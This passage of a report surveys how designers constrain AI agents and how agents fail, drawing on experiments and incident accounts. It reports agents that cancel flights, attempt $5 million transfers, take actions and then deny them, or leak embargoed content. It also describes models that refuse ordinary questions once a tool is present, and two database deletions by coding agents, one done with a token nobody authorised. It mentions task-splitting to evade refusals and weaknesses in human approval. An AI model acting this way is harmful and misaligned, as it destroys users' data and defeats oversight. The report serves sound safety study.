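Designers also can't rely on a model to refuse a harmful task when it sees only part of the task. In an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues, models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking parts and gave each part to a separate session, the refusal rate was between 5.5% and 16.6%.

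### Ruling out actions before the model writes them

Many systems let the model propose any action and then check it against a set of rules. Cao and colleagues consider this fragile, because the rules have to anticipate everything an unrestricted model might write. They prefer to build the constraints into generation. An action mask gives every forbidden action a probability of zero, so the model can't propose it.

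Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the unrestricted model takes action *a*, and let *C* be the set of actions that satisfy all the rules. The masked model then takes a permitted action with probability

*p*′(*a*) = *p*(*a*) / (sum of *p* over all actions in *C*),

and a forbidden one with probability zero. Suppose an agent that manages a database would delete old records with probability 90%, read from the wrong table with probability 8%, and ask the user what to do with probability 2%. A mask that forbids deletion leaves the last two, and their probabilities become 8/10 = 80% and 2/10 = 20%.

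The mask prevents the deletion with certainty, which a warning in the model's instructions could not do. But it also makes a poor action, which the model had rated at only 8%, the most likely choice. A mask keeps the agent within the rules, but there may be no permitted action that suits the task.

A further complication is that a model writes an action one token at a time. Cao and colleagues mask tokens that would lead to a forbidden action, and state that masking preserves the model's order of preference among the permitted actions. Their formula does preserve that order, but blocking token by token can change it. In the database language SQL, a command that begins with "WITH" may go on to read records or delete them, while one that begins with "SELECT" normally just reads. Suppose that, of every 100 commands the model would write, 90 begin with "WITH", 89 of which delete something, and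 the other ten begin with "SELECT".

Under the formula, the one permitted "WITH" command would get a probability of 1/11, or 9%. But if the software blocks a token only when no permitted command can follow it, the model will still begin with "WITH" 90% of the time and must then complete that command, even though it originally gave the command a low probability. Blocking "WITH" altogether would avoid this but would also remove a legitimate command.

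A mask also needs rules that a program can check while the action is incomplete. "Only read from this database" is easy to check this way, but "Don't reveal anything confidential" is much harder, because the same sentence may be confidential in one email and public in another. The mask that Cao and colleagues describe can take the agent's situation into account, so a designer could forbid email once the agent has read the salary file, but the designer has to think of that combination in advance.

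### Blocking actions at run time

Checks on actions that an agent has already proposed are easier to add to an existing agent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a gate that applies fixed rules to each action before it runs. Together with a sandbox, a closed environment that contains the effects of whatever runs inside it, the gate cut the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%. The gate also appeared to refuse 20.4% of legitimate actions, though a case-by-case review lowered that estimate to 11.1%. Fixed rules take few resources to run and produce consistent results, but they work only against the kinds of danger a designer can list.

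*SPA* (2026) shows that blocking the last few attacks can sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Its agent makes a plan before it reads untrusted data. In the most useful configuration, it completed 53.0% of its tasks, and four attacks succeeded. The researchers then added a check that keeps untrusted data from being used as an argument to a sensitive tool. With this check, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of its tasks. The check stopped about half of all runs because many ordinary tasks consist of taking information from one place and using it in another.

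Losing 24 points of usefulness to stop four attacks may be reasonable for a bank, where all four successful attacks in this test occurred, even though the loss looks too large in general. The share of test attacks that succeed understates the danger, because an attacker who finds a method that works can use it again.

### Replacing a dangerous action with a safe one

Refusing to act can cause harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that steers a car towards an obstacle at high speed. If a guardrail only blocks the agent's next command, the car hits the obstacle.

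They borrow a device from control engineering called a safety filter. A monitor predicts whether the agent's proposed action would still leave a way to avoid failure. If it would, the action goes ahead. If not, the filter substitutes an action from a fallback policy, a second decision-maker whose only aim is to stay safe. The monitor relies on the quantity

*V* = max over policies (min over time ℓ),

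where ℓ is the distance from failure at a given moment, and is negative once failure has occurred. For each possible way of continuing, the filter considers the closest approach to failure, and *V* is the value for the best of them. If the best available route passes two metres from the obstacle, *V* is 2. If every route ends in a collision, *V* is negative, and the filter should have intervened earlier.

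The driving experiment also shows the difference between safe actions and safe plans. The agent had a fixed option set of three commands: steer left, go straight or steer right. None is dangerous in itself, and removing any of them would make the car harder to control. Whether a command is safe depends on where the car is and what it can do next.

ReGuard, a small language model trained as a filter, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of simulated drives when it did the steering itself. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, did so in 39.5% of drives in the same role. A filter with direct access to the simulator's data succeeded in 85.2%, so ReGuard came fairly close to what was possible. A filter that could only block had the fewest collisions, but only because blocking ended the simulation, and the cars reached their goal no more often than with no filter.

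A serious weakness of ReGuard is that it correctly identified only 56% of the actions from which it could not recover, so it overestimated its ability to rescue the car. Training it also requires a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that detects when failure occurs. Both exist for collisions. In a shopping test, failure meant exceeding a $50 budget, which is just as easy to define. ReGuard avoided it from seven of eight starting positions, as did GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. Designers would find it much harder to simulate the consequences of a tactless email to a client.

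The case for building constraints into generation is strongest when a rule can identify a bad action from the action alone, such as deleting records. Run-time correction suits dangers that depend on what happens next, provided a good substitute action exists. *APPA* (2026), which tested agents on office-like tasks, gives some evidence that the substitute matters as much as the block. When the researchers removed the plans that helped the agent recover after a block, still no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 35.0% of its tasks.

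### Do agents do better when they write code?

An agent that makes structured tool calls must wait for each result before choosing the next call. If it writes a program instead, the program can call many tools, retry failed steps and calculate values that no tool provides. *CodeAct* (2024) popularised this approach by reporting success rates up to 20% higher than with structured tool calls on tasks that needed several tools.

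Newer experiments mostly agree. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on controlling simulated robots, once through tool calls and once through code. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three smaller models on tasks in a mock office with tools for billing, calendars and similar work. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on whether they called the right functions with the right arguments. The table includes three of those 14.

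| Test | Model | Success with tool calls | Success with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 robot tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% | 71.7% |
| 119 office tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% |
| 119 office tasks | Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| 119 office tasks | Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% |
| 309 function-calling tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| 309 function-calling tasks | Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
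| 309 function-calling tasks | GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |

The programs called the same predefined functions that the other agents used as tools, so the gains came mainly from the freedom to combine actions. In one robot task, both agents dropped a coffee pot that they were supposed to put on a stove. The agent that wrote code had no tool for picking up a fallen pot, so it combined the tools it had to work out the tilt from the lid, turn the pot upright and set it on the burner.

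Code solved 96 robot tasks that tool calls did not, but tool calls also solved 36 that code did not. Both agents could consult the model equally often, but a program can carry out many actions per consultation, which gave code an advantage on long tasks. In the test by Patel and colleagues, code matched or beat tool calls for 11 of the 14 models. The other three, all older OpenAI models, often wrote line breaks incorrectly, so their programs crashed.

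Rai had told the models what kind of result each function returns. Without those hints, success with code fell to 66.4% for Gemma and 16.0% for Nemotron, well below their rates with ordinary tool calls. Qwen did almost as well without them. Moving a weaker model from tools to code could therefore make it both less useful and harder to control.

None of these comparisons measured how often the agents did harm. Rai cites a study by Felendler and colleagues in which code saved time and money but gave attackers more ways in. A designer can keep some control by running programs in a sandbox that lets them reach the outside world only through approved functions. Software can then check each function call as the program makes it, but these checks would miss any files or network connections the program could open directly.

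Agents with few such restrictions still fail most long computer tasks. In *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could use both a command line and the screen, and it fully completed 29 of 105 tasks. It completed 10 of the 30 tasks (33%) where it used only the command line, and 19 of the 75 (25%) where it also used the mouse or keyboard. The difference could be due to chance, and the tasks that needed a mouse may have been harder.

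### Using a computer through its screen

An agent that operates a computer through its screen is very hard to restrict, even though it has only a few kinds of action, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a tool for sending email, which has a recipient, a subject and a text, with a click, which has only two coordinates. A program can compare the recipient with a list of approved addresses. But the same click may log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen, and a program cannot determine which from the coordinates.

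In a version of plan-then-execute adapted to this setting, one model writes the whole plan without seeing the screen. A second model looks at the screen while the plan runs and answers the plan's questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The answers determine which branch of the plan the software follows, but nothing on the screen can add a new branch.

Because the planner can't see the screen, its plans have to cover everything that might appear. They averaged about 41 function calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in an earlier system for agents with typed tools. Under this design, the leading models retained at most 57% of the performance they achieved when they could see the screen and adjust as they went. Smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a detailed plan made up for their weaker reasoning.

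The protection is also incomplete. An attacker can't add a new action, but a fake cookie banner can trick the second model into following a branch already in the plan, which makes the agent click the attacker's link. This is another case of the combination problem, since each branch may be reasonable in the situation the planner wrote it for.

### Can a program check free code for safety?

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that when agents can run any code, no method of inspecting programs before they run can work perfectly for all agents. They describe an agent that first runs a harmless program *p* and then, if *p* ever finishes, runs a dangerous program *q*. Predicting whether this agent will do harm means predicting whether *p* will finish. This is the halting problem, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no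 algorithm can solve it for every program.

Real computers have limited memory and time, so the question is answerable in principle. Franco and Gershenson show that it is then PSPACE-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. The check could therefore take far longer than the task itself.

These results concern the worst case. A designer may still be able to prove that a particular program is harmless, and most programs that an agent writes to rename files or add up invoices are much simpler than the ones in the proof. A checker that approved only programs it could prove safe would never approve a dangerous one. But it would also have to reject some harmless programs, and the agent couldn't do the tasks that depended on them. If the checker approves only programs that someone has reviewed in advance, the agent is back to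 choosing from a fixed list.

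## What do AI models do when none of their options is right?

When nothing on a model's fixed list of options is right, the model can avoid harm only by noticing this and abstaining. Researchers have tested whether models do so by removing the right answer from medical exam questions and by giving agents tools that can't do what the user wants. In both situations, models often pick a wrong option.

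### Medical questions without a right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a collection based on the American medical licensing exam, and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 questions. Six models answered both versions, reasoning step by step, and all did worse on the altered one. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B.

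The medical facts are the same in both versions, so Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models rely more on familiar answer patterns than on reasoning. But the altered question may also be harder. A model can answer the original by finding the option that fits better than the others, but even a model that ranks the options perfectly could fail to recognize that none fits well enough. The gap between a catalogue program's top two scores has the same weakness, because it only compares the options with each other. Doctors might also have done worse on the altered questions, but the researchers didn't test any.

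Answer options help models a lot. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical questions, and their average accuracy fell from 82.3% with answer choices to 50.9% without them. Lucky guesses explain only part of this drop. A model that could answer 50.9% of the questions unaided and guessed at random among four options on the rest would score about 63%. Most of the remaining 19 points probably come from recognising the right answer or eliminating wrong ones, neither of which helps when the right answer is missing.

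More recent models still make the error. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models and model versions on 2,382 clinical questions after replacing the right answer with "none of the above". One of them, Jev, scores the options it receives and does not write free text. All 23 had to answer without reasoning first, and accuracy fell for 21 of them.

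| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | Accuracy with "none of the above" in its place | Same, on questions the model first got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.14 | 77.7% | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.6% | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 82.3% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| D3-27B | 82.5% | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model | 72.1% | 51.1% | 54.8% |

The last column suggests that a lack of medical knowledge is not the main problem. When the right answer was removed from questions they had answered correctly, most of these models picked a wrong one in almost three cases out of ten. Some of the original answers will have been lucky guesses, but probably not that many.

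The larger commercial models have improved, but they still often fail to recognise that none of the options is right. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a test in which some questions have no correct option and others can't be answered at all. All twelve models tested gave confident answers even when the correct option was absent. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with two other models. When the correct option was missing, the small gpt-4.1-nano recognised this 19.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 67.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 answered 84.9% of all the questions correctly, but its average confidence was still high when it was wrong.

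### The wording of the exit option

When none of the listed answers is right, how often a model takes an exit option depends on the option's wording. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan et al., 2026) tested 17 models on two sets of exam questions and on real clinical cases from a medical journal. It replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and kept three wrong answers. On the clinical cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. With four options, random guessing would pick the exit 25% of the time.

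The researchers then offered the models both "None of the Above" and "I don't know", and told them to choose "I don't know" if they weren't certain enough to make a diagnosis. GPT-5.2 chose it in fewer than 1% of cases. On the clinical cases, the model picked wrong diagnoses three percentage points more often than before, although on one set of exam questions it picked them slightly less often. Only four of the 17 models did what one would expect and changed some of their wrong answers to "I don't know".

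When Guo and colleagues raised the number of wrong options from one to three, GPT-5.2 became less likely to reject them all when none was right. Its rejection rate fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy did when the right answer was present. A longer list of wrong options gives the model more chances to find one plausible.

In practice, the right answer is usually among the options, so a model has to distinguish the questions it should answer from those it should skip. Du and colleagues tested this by keeping the right answer and adding an "abstain" option. Without that option, Jev-1.14 was wrong on about 23% of the questions. With it, the model abstained on only 4.4%, and its accuracy on the rest was just half a percentage point higher. Kev-4B, a small model, abstained on 24% of questions and gained four points.

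### Tools whose parameters fit the request

An agent's tools can all be wrong for a request, just as every diagnosis on a list can be wrong, but the agent can normally reply in text without calling any of them. Liu and colleagues, who devised the refund agent example, found that small models are much less likely to do this when the details of a request happen to fit an unsuitable tool's parameters, the inputs a tool call requires. They call this structural alignment bias.

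In one example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The model's only tool checks sales of Nintendo Switch games. The tool needs a game title and a region, and the request supplies both, so the model can make a valid call that returns information about the wrong console.

A request and a tool are structurally aligned if every detail in the request fits exactly one parameter and no parameter is left empty. To separate structural alignment from relevance, the researchers built families of tools that take the same parameters but do different jobs, then paired each request with the wrong tool from the family. This gave 5,050 cases in which any call was an error. For comparison, they paired requests with tools at random, as earlier tests had usually done. They then added up to four matching parameters to the requests and tools.

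| Model | Wrong calls, random tool | Wrong calls, matching parameters | Wrong calls, four more matching parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

A test that uses random tools would have rated all five models as almost perfect.

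The matching tools were also closer in subject to the requests, which alone could have caused the errors. To test this, the researchers changed one parameter without changing the tool's purpose. In the PlayStation example, the Nintendo tool would have a parameter for including add-on content instead of one for the region. The change made the tool no more useful, but in tests of this kind Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls fell from 53.4% to 23.2%. Shared wording doesn't explain the effect either. When the researchers moved details of the request from the parameters to the tool's description, the description became more similar to the request, yet the models made fewer wrong calls.

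These are small models, and the researchers had switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode. In a smaller test with reasoning on, reported in an appendix, the rate of wrong tool calls fell from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B. With reasoning off, the larger Qwen3-32B made wrong calls in 62.2% of cases, more than any of the smaller Qwen models on the same test.

The bias is a problem for designers who rely on typed tools, because the software's checks don't catch a wrong call when every argument is valid. A refund request, for example, usually includes a name and an amount, which is most of what a transfer tool needs. The model is more likely to make the wrong call when the details fit the tool well, and the software is also less likely to stop it.

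Liu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models and traced two sets of internal connections. One mainly compares the tool's purpose with the user's goal, and the other mainly matches details to parameters. In wrong calls, the first set was weaker and the second stronger than in correct refusals. Strengthening the first and weakening the second cut Qwen3-8B's wrong calls from 30.4% to 4.3% on tools not used to find the connections, but its accuracy on tasks that needed one tool fell from 71% to 67%.

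Simpler remedies gave mixed results. Telling the same model to say when no tool was suitable reduced its rate of wrong calls to 19.9%, and further training on correct refusals reduced it to 1.4%. But showing the model one complete example of a correct refusal more than doubled the original rate, to 63.7%. The researchers suggest that the example added another full tool definition to the prompt, which drew even more attention to the structure.

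### Do larger models avoid irrelevant tools?

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a standard set of requests for which every available tool was irrelevant. The leading models correctly called no tool 80.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% for models with openly available weights.

This may still be too favourable. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) points out that the irrelevant tools in that standard set often have nothing to do with the request, as when a user asks a customer-service program about the weather. It is harder to notice that a database of student records doesn't contain grades. *When2Call* tests closer mismatches of this kind. It also checks what a model does instead of calling a tool, since making up an answer is no better than calling the wrong tool. A good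 response would admit that the available tools can't help or, if the request lacks a detail, ask for it.

Ross and colleagues tested models that are now old, but one result shows how strongly a model can be biased toward calling tools. When questions came with no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still preferred a tool call to the other responses 67% of the time, which meant inventing the tool. Ross and colleagues attribute this to public training data, which contains many examples of calling a tool and few of declining to. When they trained another 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the right kind of response, its rate of invented tools fell from 19% to 1.2%, and it remained as good at making correct calls.

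### Counting unnecessary refusals as well

Most of these tests have a loophole. If none of the tools is ever suitable, an agent that refuses everything gets full marks, even though it would be useless as well as harmless. A model that always answers "none of the above" also gets full marks if that answer is always correct.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) closed this loophole by writing tasks in pairs. Both versions take place in the same simulated environment and differ in one respect, such as a contradictory instruction or a missing tool. The agent should complete one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, and it passes the pair only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%. An agent that ignores the details and acts at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most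 25%.

The researchers tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks covering eight reasons to abstain. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but abstained on only 59.1% of the tasks where they should have.

The category closest to a missing diagnosis is "insufficient tools", in which the agent lacks a tool that the task requires. It was the easiest of the eight categories. The models passed 67% of these pairs on average, compared with 28% of the pairs in which the agent found conflicting evidence. The last column of the table counts only the pairs whose ordinary version the model had completed, so it measures restraint separately from skill.

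| Model | Pairs passed, all categories | Pairs passed, insufficient tools | Abstained when tools were insufficient, if it could do the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 86.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 38.0% | 47.5% |

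The top three models abstained in every "insufficient tools" task whose ordinary version they could do, so they failed a pair only when they failed its ordinary task. These results are much better than those on structural alignment. These models are larger, and removing a tool may often leave nothing similar, whereas the structural alignment tests always included a lookalike. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so a difference of a few points between models means little. Newer models have since replaced several of those in the table.

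Models fail to abstain in several ways, some much worse than others. In 19.7% of the tasks where the agent should have abstained, it carried on and gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 17.8%, it did nothing harmful but never told the user that it had stopped or why. In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed that it hadn't. One task asked the agent to cancel and rebook a flight under contradictory conditions. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left a real passenger without a seat. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

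The risk of irreversible harm did not make the models more careful. They abstained about as often when the task would change something, such as a file or a bank balance, as when it only required a report.

### When a tool stops a model from answering

A narrow set of tools can also make a model abstain when it shouldn't. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They repeated the questions with a related but unnecessary tool available, which for the planet question was one that looks up astronomical data. The models were free to ignore the tool and answer from memory. Across all six, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

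| Model | Correct with no tool | Correct with an unneeded tool | Called the tool | Correct with the tool and an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
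| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Llama's errors may come largely from calling the tool, but Flash-Lite rarely called it. Flash-Lite could identify an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. A test that checked only for irrelevant calls would have given Flash-Lite a high score, even though the model failed to answer about three in four questions.

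The added instruction told the models that tools were optional and did not limit which questions they could answer. It restored most of the lost answers, but on questions that did need the tool, GPT-OSS 20B's use of it fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers fell from 95.4% to 86.8%.

The effect varied widely between models, and two of the six showed almost none, so the overall average is a poor predictor for any particular product. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and each had only one tool at a time. Even so, the experiment shows that a designer who gives a model a short list of tools may unintentionally restrict its text replies.

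Tools can also cause a model to miss questions it would otherwise get right, though the evidence for this is weaker. On easy school mathematics, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% when it could use tools, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 98.0% to 86.5%. The researchers classed a question as easy if the model usually got it right without tools, and they appear to have used those same answers as the baseline. Some of the fall could be chance, because a model that was lucky the first time will tend to do worse on a second attempt. On difficult questions, tools helped most models a great deal.

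### How far does the parallel with premature closure hold?

A model that calls the Nintendo tool behaves much like a doctor who hears wheezing and settles on asthma, since both accept an answer that fits only part of the evidence. But the doctor stops looking for other explanations too early, whereas a model that must answer immediately, like those in Du's test, has no chance to look for them.

If stopping too early were the main cause, longer reasoning should remove most of the errors. It removed between a third and two-fifths of the wrong calls by the two Qwen models. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning increased how often models chose "None of the Above" by an average of only 2.4 to 8.5 points, depending on the set of questions. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost half its accuracy in Bedi's test even though it reasoned step by step. The two reasoning models in that test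 lost the least accuracy, so better reasoning probably helps, but there must be other causes too.

Training is a likely cause. Zeng and colleagues followed models through a common kind of training that rewards only a correct final answer, and found that the models called tools more and more often as it went on. Such training doesn't penalize needless calls. When the researchers also rewarded economical tool use, the number of rounds of tool calls fell by more than 60% with no loss of accuracy. Guo and colleagues blame another kind of training, in which people's ratings of a model's answers teach it to be helpful and agreeable. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

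The effect of wording is also evidence against premature closure. A doctor who had failed to think of heart failure would not think of it because an option on a form was renamed. But GPT-5.2 rejected all the wrong diagnoses twice as often when the opt-out option was worded "None of the Above" as when it was worded "I don't know". The patients and the wrong diagnoses were the same, so in many cases the model was evidently able to reject the list but did not do so when the option was "I don't know".

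Models resemble the students in the Berlin checklist experiment more closely in their confidence. The students' confidence was no guide to whether the right diagnosis was missing, and the same is often true of models. The researcher Maximin Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same confidence score for patients unlike any in their training as for textbook cases. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to find the area of a triangle but had only a body-mass calculator. It entered the triangle's height as a person's height, and its measured uncertainty was too low to trigger a safeguard.

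Malagnino and colleagues found that a model's internal activity contains a separate signal of whether the tool suits the request. They compared safeguards that each blocked 5% of necessary tool calls. One based on the model's uncertainty about its own words stopped 35% of inappropriate calls, while one that also used the suitability signal stopped 52%. The models were fairly small, but the result suggests that being unsure and having no suitable option are partly different conditions, and that a safeguard for one will miss many cases of the other.

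The closest match to a clinician's error comes from AgentAbstain. In some of its tasks, the reason to stop appears only while the agent is working, such as when two documents disagree. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent received the warning sign from a tool and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.4, for example, noted that a document was marked confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. The Berlin students similarly wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose another.

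Because the causes differ, a remedy that works for clinicians may not work for models, and vice versa. A general reminder to consider alternatives did little for medical students, but a short instruction restored 28 to 46 points of accuracy in the four models most affected by an unneeded tool. Designers can also retrain a model on examples of refusal, or change a tool's parameters so that they no longer match requests the tool can't serve. A worked example of a correct refusal doubled Qwen3-8B's error rate, although it would be a sensible way to teach a student.

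## Can people oversee an agent that composes its own actions?

Models often go ahead even when none of their options is right, so many designers have a person approve what an agent does. A reviewer can check a fixed option set once, before release. An agent that writes its own commands produces actions nobody has seen before, so the reviewer has to judge each one as it comes up.

In case-by-case review, the reviewer can know the circumstances of each action. The payment company's transfer tool is fine for paying a supplier but wrong for a refund, and someone who approves the tool before release can't know which it will be used for. But the work of case-by-case review grows with the number of actions, and the reviewer usually has other things to do.

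### The reviewer's load

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, 1% of them are harmful, and the reviewer catches 70% of the harmful ones. (These figures are assumptions.) If *n* is the number of actions, *h* the harmful share and *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches, the number missed is

*n* × *h* × (1 − *d*) = 200 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.6 a day,

or 150 in a year of 250 working days. The next table shows what happens as the agent gets busier and the reviewer's attention falls.

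| Actions per day | Time for each, if the reviewer does nothing else for eight hours | Harmful actions caught | Missed per day | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 seconds | 70% | 0.6 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 70% | 3 | 750 |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 40% | 6 | 1,500 |
| 2,000 | 14 seconds | 40% | 12 | 3,000 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the number of actions rises tenfold and the number of misses twentyfold.

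Now suppose the agent can only choose from 100 fixed actions, uses them equally often, and one of them is harmful. The same reviewer reads the list before release and has a 30% chance of missing the harmful action, in which case the agent will take it twice a day. The expected harm is still 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 actions a day, but the reviewer has read 100 entries once instead of 200 proposals every day. A second reviewer who makes independent mistakes would cut the expected harm to 0.18 but would require another 100 readings. After the first accident, the designer can permanently delete the entry.

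The comparison makes the fixed list look better than it is, because it assumes that an action is either harmful or harmless whatever the circumstances. When harm depends on the situation, people cannot find it by reading the list in advance.

### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%, which the company takes as a sign that many people approve them by reflex.

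A high approval rate is weak evidence about whether reviewers are paying attention. The reviewer in the example above, who catches 70% of harmful actions and never rejects a harmless one, would approve 99.3% of all proposals. Testing reviewers' attention requires showing them a dangerous command and seeing what they do.

Anthropic studied whether people catch dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier that judged the same commands blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped just six that the classifier let through, so using both would have caught 943 (89.6%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but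 only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had little reason to be careful, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing they valued was at risk. They knew they were taking part in a study, but not what it measured. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. People guarding their own databases would probably catch more than 13.6%, but low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

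Many users had stopped reviewing individual actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Such a rule approves an open-ended set of actions that nobody has reviewed, even though it looks like an entry in a fixed option set. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

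It may be quite reasonable to approve prompts without checking the actions. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking 200 actions takes six hours and 40 minutes and catches 1.4 harmful ones, or almost five hours per catch. That is too much time if the usual mistake is an overwritten scratch file. But a similar prompt appears before a command that deletes a company's records.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work before it starts, in terms the user can compare with what they wanted, whereas judging a single command may require tracing its effects through several files. The gap is consistent with the finding from medicine that people over-rely more on advice that is harder to verify. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure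 how many dangerous plans they catch.

### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev runs an online platform for data-engineering courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he recounts how he in effect approved the deletion of its entire infrastructure in February 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and records them in a "state file". He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began to build everything again.

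Grigorev noticed this when he saw Terraform creating a long list of resources, and he stopped it. He then told the agent to delete the duplicates and gave it an archive from the old computer. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live platform. The agent then announced that it would run "terraform destroy", since this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates by other means. That seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's cloud division, which hosted the platform, restored the data about 24 hours later.

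The same person caught one error and missed a far worse one on the same evening. He could see a list of what the program was doing when he caught the first, but for the second he saw a sensible-sounding sentence and a two-word command whose effect depended on a file he hadn't looked at. He now reads every Terraform plan himself and runs the commands by hand.

In a second case, no one had the chance to object. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how PocketOS, the car-rental software company he founded, lost its database on 24 April 2026. According to Crane, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a mismatch between login credentials. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Nobody had asked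 it to delete anything. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

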